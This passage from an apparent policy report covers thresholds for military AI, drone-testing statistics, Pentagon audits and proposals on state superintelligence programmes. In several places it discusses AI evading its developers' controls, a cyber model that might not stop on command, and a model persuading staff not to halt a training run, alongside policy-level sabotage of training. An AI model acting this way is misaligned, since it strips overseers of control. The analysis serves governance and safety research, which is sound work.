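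The swarm could also run on models far too small to reach a compute threshold, like those on Ukraine's drones. It would clearly count as weaponised under the effects-based definition, and its sponsor could use the proposed tests with degraded sensors and jamming to check whether the drones still recognise scattered tanks. The army should be more careful if it adds a general-purpose model to divide the targets among the drones. NSPM-11 encourages officials to adopt new models quickly, and the developer may supply high scores for planning and reasoning, but those scores are not evidence that the combined system can tell a tank from a tractor.

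People designed these thresholds for cases like the model with cyber abilities. Under a compute threshold, its developer could have to plan tests before training begins and run them on each saved version. If one version took over a realistic test network, the developer would have to protect the model against theft before training it further, and an outside assessor would repeat the test. Officials could then agree to a staged release, starting with infrastructure companies. At present the American developer can decline to take part, though after June it might hesitate to. The company would have duties if it sold the model in Europe, because an office assistant isn't an exclusively military product.

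If a government has restricted a model's release because a test showed it can break into a network, it needs further evidence before using the model against an adversary. It needs to know whether the model will stay inside the target network and stop when its operators tell it to.

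## Conditions for a state programme to build superintelligence

In a national programme to build superintelligence, the decision to train the system may matter more than any later decision about its use. With most AI systems, officials can respond to a bad test result by refusing to field the system or by switching it off. That may not work with AI that greatly outperforms its developers, because it might evade their controls before they had finished testing it. If it stayed under their control, its owner could gain a military lead that no rival could reverse.

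Most proposals for a state programme refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of cognitive task. A government that built AGI would soon have to decide whether to build superintelligence, because AGI could speed up the design of its successors by doing AI research.

Writers disagree about what a state should want from superintelligence. Some want their own country to have it first. Others want no country to gain a decisive lead, and expect states to sabotage any project that comes close to gaining one. A third group wants to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone, and would ban large training runs by treaty until researchers know how to control the resulting systems.

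### Building it first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in MeriTalk). It wanted AI and data-centre companies to receive multi-year contracts and priority in buying supplies, but did not say how much Congress should spend.

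The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the US president from a Washington think tank, contains a fuller plan. The think tank wants several crash programmes in parallel, and argues that the country can afford more than one because AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did. A general would lead the construction of a computing cluster on a military base, where permits come quickly. A national infrastructure bank would offer long-term loans, guarantees and equity. The think tank also recommends compulsory cybersecurity standards, protection for trained models and strict export controls. It wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States. The memo does not estimate the total cost or the electricity required.

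Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the largest training cluster to cost more than $1 trillion and draw about 100 gigawatts by around 2030. Running all year at that power, it would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the electricity that the United States generated in 2022. He wanted data centres to have no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base, and researchers to be vetted and work in secure rooms.

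The best argument for a national project is that somebody will probably build superintelligence anyway. A government can guard a model against foreign spies better than a company can, and voters have some control over it. Aschenbrenner also argued, on safety grounds, that a country with a lead of two years rather than two months can stop for several months if something goes wrong without losing its lead.

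That argument works only if leaders would use their lead to be cautious, and these proposals set an objective that gives them little reason to. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to "secure dominance for the next century". A sponsor who had to satisfy the Weinberger tests would need to explain what political result this dominance should produce, and what would happen to China once the United States had it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks a project's leaders should plan from the start to use any decisive advantage without violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. She doubts that this is possible, and thinks they should turn to diplomacy if it isn't.

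Leaders may also misjudge how far ahead they are. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe they had taken too many risks because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore have a body separate from the teams building AGI track China's progress, since those teams gain money and freedom when China looks close.

### Deterrence by sabotage

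A rival might not wait to find out what the winner intended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence on this point. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also founded the think tank that wrote the memo on crash programmes. Their argument runs as follows:

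1. Superintelligence would speed up all military innovation. It might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or produce a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.
2. The fastest way to build it is to let AI systems do AI research, with each generation designing the next. At full speed, people would most likely lose control of this process.
3. A rival's survival is therefore at stake whether the project succeeds or fails.
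4. Sabotage is easier than protection. Insiders and hackers can corrupt training data or the model itself, and missiles can hit any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars.
5. A government that understands all this will expect rivals to disable its project before completion, so it has little to gain from racing.

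Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of escalation: espionage, then secret interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

The political objective is a balance in which no state can dominate the others, an aim that rivals could share. But the argument relies heavily on sabotage being dependable. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a detected intrusion might delay the project by weeks rather than end it. A state that ran several programmes in parallel would be even harder to stop. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that a government retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur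 has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a training run will produce.

The threat of attack also lacks a clear trigger. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes sparing data centres that only run consumer services and targeting "destabilizing" projects, meaning bids for a monopoly on power. It gives no amount of computation or test score that would make a project destabilising. It says a state can expect an attack "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the threshold depends on the judgement of a foreign leader, who may change it or leave office. The paper calls for states to make the steps of the escalation ladder common knowledge, and it lists defining escalation thresholds among the hard problems that remain. One possible trigger is a specific act, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without a person approving each new model.

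### A ban until it can be done safely

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants states to set the threshold in a written agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's main limits are on the computation used in training.

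| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned its training. People could keep using existing models. The limit must apply before there is a model to test, so Scher and his colleagues set it at an amount of computation they expect to be safe with 2025 methods.

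A second limit makes the first one enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone trying to cheat with one small undeclared cluster would make slow progress.

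Like other fixed compute thresholds, both limits would weaken as methods improved. At the rate Scher and his colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

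The draft therefore bans some research too, including more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. This is the most controversial part, and the authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the ban seems to follow from the draft's objective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes this draft as its model, rests on the same reasoning, that progress would continue through data and algorithms if states controlled only computation. The paper leaves open which research to prohibit, but a treaty would have to specify it. That is difficult because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

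These limits would barely affect most of today's military AI, including the small models that guide drones. A new general-purpose model good enough to break into networks would probably exceed the limits, at least at first, so its developer wouldn't be allowed to train it.

Scher and his colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI and give up America's lead. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies that, and note that many experts put the risk at around this level. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will think the treaty gives up too much, particularly as the ban might last for decades. They suggest lifting the ban once there is a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are loose, and the proposal doesn't include a test that would show when researchers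 had met them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors object to a voluntary moratorium because, they argue, armed forces want exactly the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, so each side would carry on in secret. They conclude that a treaty needs both verification and a threat of force. The institute's draft includes both, and it allows a member to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres only if sanctions and diplomacy fail. The deterrence theory and the treaty therefore differ mainly in whether states agree beforehand on what would justify an attack.

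### Checkpoints inside a national project

A state that goes ahead needs a way to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but she describes how a single government project could control it. Work would halt at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before the main training run, once its plans are final;
2. after that run, before further training that adapts the model to particular uses and adds safety features;
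3. before the project's own staff use the model, for instance to speed up their research;
4. before the model gets access to any new systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case for continuing, with a plan for emergencies. A separate team would estimate the probability of each disaster the next step might cause, such as losing control of the model. A board of civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, would then decide by supermajority whether to continue. If the staff couldn't show that the next step was safe, the work would stop, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous. By contrast, Hegseth's counter-drone memo puts the burden of proof on whoever refuses.

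Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. The request would go to a duty officer who has no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade the officer to refuse. The person who stopped the run would then have perhaps an hour to justify it to the project's auditors and risk team. If the concern was credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would have the final say on resuming. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. A saboteur on the staff could abuse the power to halt a run, but could cause only a short delay before someone more senior had to agree to extend it.

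A single project has the advantage that no domestic competitor can get ahead by skipping a checkpoint, though foreign competitors still can. The hardest case is one in which a board refuses permission while the president believes China is weeks from building superintelligence. Congress can make the board's decision legally binding, but a president who thought the country's survival was at stake might look for a way around it.

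The plan also leaves out most of the numbers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set the acceptable risk but doesn't suggest a figure. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hendrycks and his co-authors recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk from known physics, but nobody has an established method for calculating the risk from a new model.

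The proposal also doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, the tests that would reveal an intolerable ability, or how much larger a training run must be before it needs a new vote. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how far AI may speed up the project's research, since a thirtyfold acceleration could require thirty times as many hours of human review, but she doesn't set that limit. She accepts that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that adopted the checkpoints should therefore expect them to delay AGI, and should not promise a delivery date.

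### What a rival could check

Checkpoints protect a rival only if it knows about them. China could find a giant American data centre by satellite and estimate its electricity use, but it couldn't see whether a board had voted to stop, so a paused project might look much like one that was still racing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States tell China if it pauses because of catastrophic risk, ideally with evidence of the abilities that prompted the pause, and open talks on a treaty. The evidence would have to convince China without teaching it how to reproduce those abilities.

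Inspectors can't tell whether a data centre is following the rules just by visiting it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no such physical trace. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that enforce rules or report whether they are being followed. One design would stop running unless its licence was regularly renewed. Another would restrict which other chips it could connect to, so that nobody could build a large cluster from it. A more flexible version could block specified kinds of work, and its proponents think about 18 months of concerted research could produce convincing prototypes.

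No state should rely on such chips yet. Scher and his colleagues think current designs probably have security flaws that would let an owner bypass the monitoring, and an owner could also refuse to install the necessary updates. Until the technology matures, they want inspectors permanently on site or the chips switched off. Undeclared chips would send no reports, so governments would first have to find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and informants.

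The treaty's training limit is the easiest of the proposed lines for a rival to see, because it is a published number. But surprise inspections need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also permits lighter monitoring of sensitive military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a prohibited run, though armed forces would probably not accept the treaty otherwise. Both countries would keep spying on each other, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

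Research is harder to monitor than training. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if they leave for secret projects. But a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could go undetected. To be certain that no such group existed, a state would need a level of surveillance that most democracies would refuse.

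Evaluators inside companies might supply some of the missing evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September 2026, called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. American evaluators could tell the US government whether a company had crossed a threshold, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe them unless it helped choose them or could check their findings.

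### Whether the threat of sabotage makes war more likely

A credible threat of sabotage could prevent the most dangerous kind of race without years of treaty negotiations. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect the threat to encourage openness, because a state whose data centres run only ordinary services has good reason to prove it. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

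The danger is greatest when a government thinks that time is running out. If China believed, even on poor evidence, that an American project would give the United States permanent superiority within months, waiting would seem riskier than attacking. Faster AI research would leave less time to check the evidence. The United States would face the same temptation with a Chinese project.

Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. But an attack doesn't deter a victim that mistakes it for a software fault, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a genuine fault. Attackers who want to deter a rival have to reveal what they can do, which invites retaliation.

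Iran is the usual precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to destroy many of its uranium centrifuges in 2010, and no war followed at the time. But the sabotage didn't end the dispute, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders might not believe the attacker meant to stop there.

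The institute's treaty would reduce this danger among its members, who would promise not to treat a proportionate attack on a prohibited project as aggression. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. The draft would also permit attacks on countries that never joined and so made no such promise. The institute appeals to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. A project that might become dangerous in a year also falls well short of Webster's "instant, overwhelming" necessity. A member that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period, and a major power would be unlikely to accept that demand from its main rival.

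No such treaty is close. In late September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But on 25 September his administration announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a Chinese statement calls it an AI dialogue, so the two may not yet agree on its subject. The incident channel could still reduce the risk of a mistaken accusation, because a government whose training run had failed could ask about it before retaliating. Scher and his colleagues list hotlines and sharing the locations of large data centres among the steps states could take immediately. Neither step requires the two governments to agree on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

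## Whether testing and resources are adequate

Nobody can apply a threshold to an AI system without measuring what the system does. A defence ministry has to know how often a drone picks the wrong vehicle, for example, and a regulator has to know whether a model can break into a network. Officials' ability to find these things out depends partly on statistics and partly on having enough staff who know how to test.

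### How many trials a threshold takes

Suppose a ministry requires the swarm's drones to have an error rate below 1 in 1,000, where an error is an attack on the wrong vehicle. Testers run n trials and count the errors. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out an error rate if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of doing so well. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after n trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

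Thirty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10 percent, and 300 show that it is below about 1 percent. Meeting the ministry's figure takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, about 4,700 with one, or about 6,300 with two. Testers also have to decide in advance how they will respond to an error, because if they keep going until the total looks good enough, they give a bad system several chances to pass.

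Even a drone with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the ministry allows, would get through 3,000 trials without an error only about 22 percent of the time. Its sponsor would have to pay for a longer test or build a drone much better than the threshold requires. At ten live trials a day, even the 3,000-trial test would take 300 days. A simulator could run 3,000 attacks overnight, but testers would still need live trials to check that its fog, engine heat and camera noise resemble the real thing.

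Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. An army that made 10,000 such attacks in a war would expect to hit about ten wrong vehicles, some of which might be buses. Political leaders have to decide whether to accept the number of errors that testers estimate.

Combining safeguards and testing each one separately takes fewer trials. If a drone proposes a wrong target 1 time in 100, and its operator misses 1 in 10 of those errors, wrong attacks happen 1 time in 1,000. Testers could support the first figure with 300 error-free trials of the drone, and the second with 30 trials in which operators reject every wrong target they are shown. That makes 330 trials instead of 3,000, and it gives more confidence in the combined figure because a bad system would have to pass both tests by chance. If the errors are independent, a drone and operator who together made 1 wrong attack in 1,000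 would pass both tests at most about 0.2 percent of the time.

Relying on an operator to catch a drone's errors reduces the testing the drone needs, but this assumes that the two fail independently. Fog that causes errors in the drone's software also blurs the picture on the operator's screen. An operator who has approved hundreds of correct targets in a row may also be less alert than one who knows he is in a test. When the enemy jams the link, the operator can't intervene, so the drone has to meet the full standard by itself.

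### When the conditions change

Repeated trials provide less evidence if they resemble one another. Suppose the 3,000 trials are images from 30 flights, with 100 images from each. Every image from one flight has the same light, season and landscape, so the drone will tend to get them all right or make the same mistake repeatedly. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images, m is the number per flight, and ρ is the correlation between errors on images from the same flight, which runs from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the images always give the same result. With ρ at only 0.1, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 275 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, and the drone no longer meets the threshold.

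A clean record can also hide a serious weakness. A drone might never err in clear weather but attack the wrong vehicle 1 time in 50 in fog. If 30 of its 3,000 trials took place in fog, it would have about a 55 percent chance of completing all 3,000 without an error. To show that it meets the standard in fog, testers would need 3,000 trials in fog. The same assurance for every combination of four landscapes, day and night, and good and bad weather would require 48,000 trials.

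Brake manufacturers face the same difficulty, but a military system also has an enemy searching for the conditions in which it fails. The drone in this example errs about 1 time in 5,000 across all weather, if fog is as rare in war as it was in the tests. An enemy who discovers that the drone errs more often in fog can wait for fog or make smoke, which raises the error rate to 1 in 50. More prewar trials would not protect against a trick that the enemy has yet to invent.

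Testers can roughly gauge this risk by hiring a team to play the enemy and recording how much time and money it needs to fool the drone. If three engineers with paint and netting can do it in an afternoon, a commander should expect the approval to be out of date within days of the first battle. If they still fail after six months, the commander can be more confident that the approval will last, though a real enemy will have more people and a stronger motive.

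Updates cause a similar problem, because test results apply only to the version tested. A developer who retrains the drone to cope with fog may make it worse in snow. If new versions arrive every month, the ministry needs 3,000 new trials a month, or about 100 a day, to maintain its assurance. It can replay old recordings through each new version in a few hours, which should catch many new faults. But developers who see the same recordings every month will gradually fit the model to them, so testers need to keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly.

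The Pentagon has begun to deal with updates and monitoring. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Units and agencies must verify that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before they deploy it, and keep monitoring those benchmarks while it operates. Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used. These are good rules, but they leave the choice of benchmark to whoever applies them. If an army used a benchmark recorded in clear weather, it would learn little about how the system performs in fog, however carefully it monitored the results.

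### The AI Readiness Framework

American weapons programmes already use technology readiness levels, which run from 1, when scientists have observed a basic principle, to 9, when a system has proved itself in operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7, which requires a prototype to work in an operational environment, and still fail as soon as it meets something unlike its training data. They propose adding an AI Readiness Framework with five criteria.

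| Criterion | What assessors ask | A reason to hold a system back |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does it stay within its commanders' intent, orders and legal limits? | A loitering drone looks for targets inside a no-strike zone |
| Justified confidence | Have varied, hostile tests shown that its error rate is acceptable for this mission? | It works in daylight but not at dusk |
| Governance | Does somebody control its versions, monitor it and have a way to shut it down? | The army can't inspect or update a supplier's model |
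| Data readiness | Does the training and test data match the conditions it will meet? | A drone for winter operations learned from summer images |
| Human readiness | Do operators know its limits, and have they practised with it? | Staff accept every recommendation without checking |

To be fully ready, a system must reach a minimum standard on all five criteria, so high accuracy can't compensate for untrained operators. This is better than averaging the scores, because a high average could hide a program's worst weakness. Developers can also see what to repair from the criterion the system fails. If the drone fails at dusk, they collect images taken at dusk, retrain it and repeat the tests. Browne and Bailey want an independent team to make the assessment, and would allow a lighter version for something like a logistics program.

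In an urgent case, Browne and Bailey would let a system deploy with one criterion only partly met, provided that officials know about the shortfall and have a plan to reduce the risk. Leaders could also knowingly accept a model whose reasoning nobody can explain, but a low score on alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment. This approach improves on the urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09 because the unit receiving the weapon would learn which criterion the weapon had not fully met. However, a partial pass needs an expiry date, as do interim approvals for counter-drone equipment.

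Browne and Bailey let whoever adopts the framework set the passing scores. They observe that a 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in a program that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. They also note that a system may need thousands of simulated sorties before anyone can be confident in it, which is consistent with the 3/n limit. Alignment is harder to score, partly because people disagree about what counts as enough. Testers can also report only that a drone respected every no-strike zone they tried, and the 3/n limit applies to that record too.

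The framework has not been through a comparable test. Browne and Bailey cite existing tools to argue that it is feasible, and recommend starting with pilot programmes, but they report no trial on an actual weapon. A pilot would have to check whether two teams independently assessing the same drone reach the same verdict. It would also need to track systems in service to see whether those that pass all five gates fail less often. The framework covers systems with a specific military task, so it can't be used to judge whether a company's new general-purpose model is safe to release.

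The phrase "justified confidence" comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress in March 2021. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out the practices behind that part of the report in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, and described them as a minimum. They warned that organisations often adopt high-level principles without working out how to put them into practice, a problem the Pentagon still had five years later.

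### Predicting how a weapon will perform

In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, the defence analyst Carol Kuntz (2025) wants the United States to have AI weapons but doubts that it can yet use the most important ones responsibly. She argues that Chinese missiles pose a growing threat to American carriers, ports and airfields, so the United States could no longer spend months assembling an army near the battlefield, as it did before the 1991 Gulf War. She proposes a "sensor and firing network" that would find hundreds or thousands of attacking vehicles, ships and aircraft, assign a weapon to each and launch. Taiwan is only about 100 miles from mainland China, so people might not have time to approve every shot.

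A president deciding whether to switch that network to autonomous operation would need a forecast of how many shots would hit the invading force and how many would hit something else. Kuntz argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to make such a forecast and does not appear to be developing them systematically. Some programmes measure their own algorithms very well, but she found no sign of metrics that the whole department could use in the field, in the command centre and in wargames.

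Separate measurements of each stage in a military network aren't enough to predict how well the whole network will perform. Suppose a network succeeds 95 percent of the time at each of three stages: identifying a target, assigning a suitable weapon, and hitting what it aims at. If errors at the three stages are unrelated, the whole sequence works about 86 percent of the time. If bad weather or a cyber attack disrupts every stage at once, it could work far less often, and nobody could calculate how much less from three separate test reports. A planner would have similar trouble combining results if one programme counted errors per image and another counted them per flight.

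Kuntz proposes giving a few senior regional and special operations commanders money and authority to experiment for two to four years. They would compete with a reorganised Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, to develop tools for measuring and predicting accuracy, and the defence secretary would then choose the best. Competition makes sense when nobody knows which method will work. But the commanders who most want the weapons would help design the tools that measure the weapons' accuracy, so somebody else should check their results.

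Kuntz relied on public information, so secret tools may exist. Still, the government's own lawyers supported her view in the Anthropic case when they argued that the Pentagon can't evaluate AI models as it would hardware. The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered would meet her criticism only if planners could use them to predict performance in untested conditions, which is harder than comparing two models on the same set of images.

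### What a combat success rate leaves out

Kuntz cites Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, as a working network on a small scale. It reportedly stops 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. A safety engineer would place a system that fails one time in ten at the very bottom of the lowest integrity level, yet Israeli towns are much safer with it. This is a good reason to set the threshold for a defensive system by comparing the system with the alternative.

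The 90 percent figure covers only one kind of error. It does not measure how often the system might fire at a friendly aircraft. The figure also depends on the scale of the attack. Kuntz points out that enough missiles arriving at once would overwhelm any defence, so the system's record against small attacks could be a poor guide to its performance against a large one.

It is harder to get a trustworthy error rate for drones that choose their own targets. Analysts need to know how many drones the army launched and what each one hit. A jammed drone may send back no picture, and what it destroyed may be a burnt wreck behind enemy lines. Units and manufacturers also have a reason to publish the videos in which their drones succeed. A claimed hit rate deserves little weight until its source gives the number of launches, explains who checked the targets and describes the jamming. For Russia's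 V2U, analysts would first have to agree on whether the drone or an operator had selected each target.

Combat data is still worth collecting. If every drone recorded its sensor data and the basis for each attack, and investigators visited a random sample of the sites they could reach, an army could estimate error rates under conditions that no test range reproduces. The first few dozen attacks would show only whether the error rate was very high, and an army would need thousands to check a standard of 1 in 1,000.

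### Ten projects under audit

The best recent evidence of how the Pentagon manages these risks comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. A 2021 memo set the policy's six broad tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

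GAO asked officials about ten of the department's AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries an NPR report. Finding risks is partly a good sign, because it shows that a team looked for them. The four teams that had identified none may have had harmless systems or may not have looked thoroughly.

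The other answers are more worrying. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them, so a precaution left out of the requirements can easily be missing from the weapon. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, an army may not discover that an enemy has learned to fool its software, or that an update has made it worse, until serious errors make the problem obvious.

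Ten projects are a small sample, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO warned against generalising from them and that the survey dates from June to August 2025. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal department instruction. The survey covered procedures, so it isn't evidence of how accurate any of the ten systems is.

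The division responsible for the policy had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The armed services and agencies have to apply the policy themselves, so the division doesn't test each of the 378 known uses, but it is supposed to supply the guidance and expertise that the services say they need.

Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026. The council where the services compare problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four services described difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

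The AI office also lost standing in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets up the Barrier Removal Board. Reporting to someone who must deliver AI quickly makes it harder for a three-person team to ask for a delay.

Spending money on experts is also difficult if managers don't know which ones they have. An earlier GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that required AI skills. The shortage extends beyond defence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes officials at federal agencies who struggled to get technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

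### Fewer independent testers

The armed services run most of their own weapons tests. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks those tests, sets testing policy and reports to Congress on whether major weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ordered an end to its contractor support within seven days and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

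Accounts of the cut vary because they are based on different measures. A drop from 94 people to 46 is a cut of about half. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 percent. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites GAO's figure of 45 positions at the office in September 2025, after a partial recovery. Military Times' later *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports cuts of 74 percent in staff and nearly 80 percent in the budget.

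Hegseth's justification was that the office had taken on redundant work that the law didn't require. That is plausible for some of the work. The services also kept their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled by the Pentagon, so not all of the drop was a loss of scrutiny. But the office's remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their own fields.

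They named electronic warfare as a particular gap. That gap matters a great deal for autonomous drones, which armies want largely because they can work under jamming. An office without enough experts in jamming can't easily judge whether a service's tests of such a drone were realistic.

Fast-track programmes receive the least attention. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes under a procedure meant to field new equipment quickly, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Staff warned that the services could use such procedures to avoid tests required by law. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

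"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. This trade-off can work if the acquisition risk is that the Pentagon will waste money on a prototype. But if the risk is that a weapon doesn't work, that risk remains until somebody tests the weapon or takes it into battle, where it becomes an operational risk. Better testing doesn't have to be slower. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) explains that GAO made 13 recommendations for improving test policy in December 2025, partly so that troops could get weapons sooner.

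Outsiders now find it harder to judge test results because the testing office has removed its annual reports from public view, including old ones, despite a legal duty to publish them online. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses from unclassified reports. That is a real danger, but the Pentagon could delay or edit sensitive passages and still publish which weapons had completed realistic tests.

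The loss of experienced people is a bigger obstacle than money because they are harder to replace. The $300 million that Hegseth hoped to save each year is less than 0.6 percent of the $54 billion requested for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027. The department lost more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about a tenth of the total, and didn't consistently analyse the effects, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Restoring the budget may not bring back a tester who has spent years learning how radars behave under jamming.

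### What each position would need

Every proposed threshold requires some resources, but not the same ones.

| Position | What officials must establish | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
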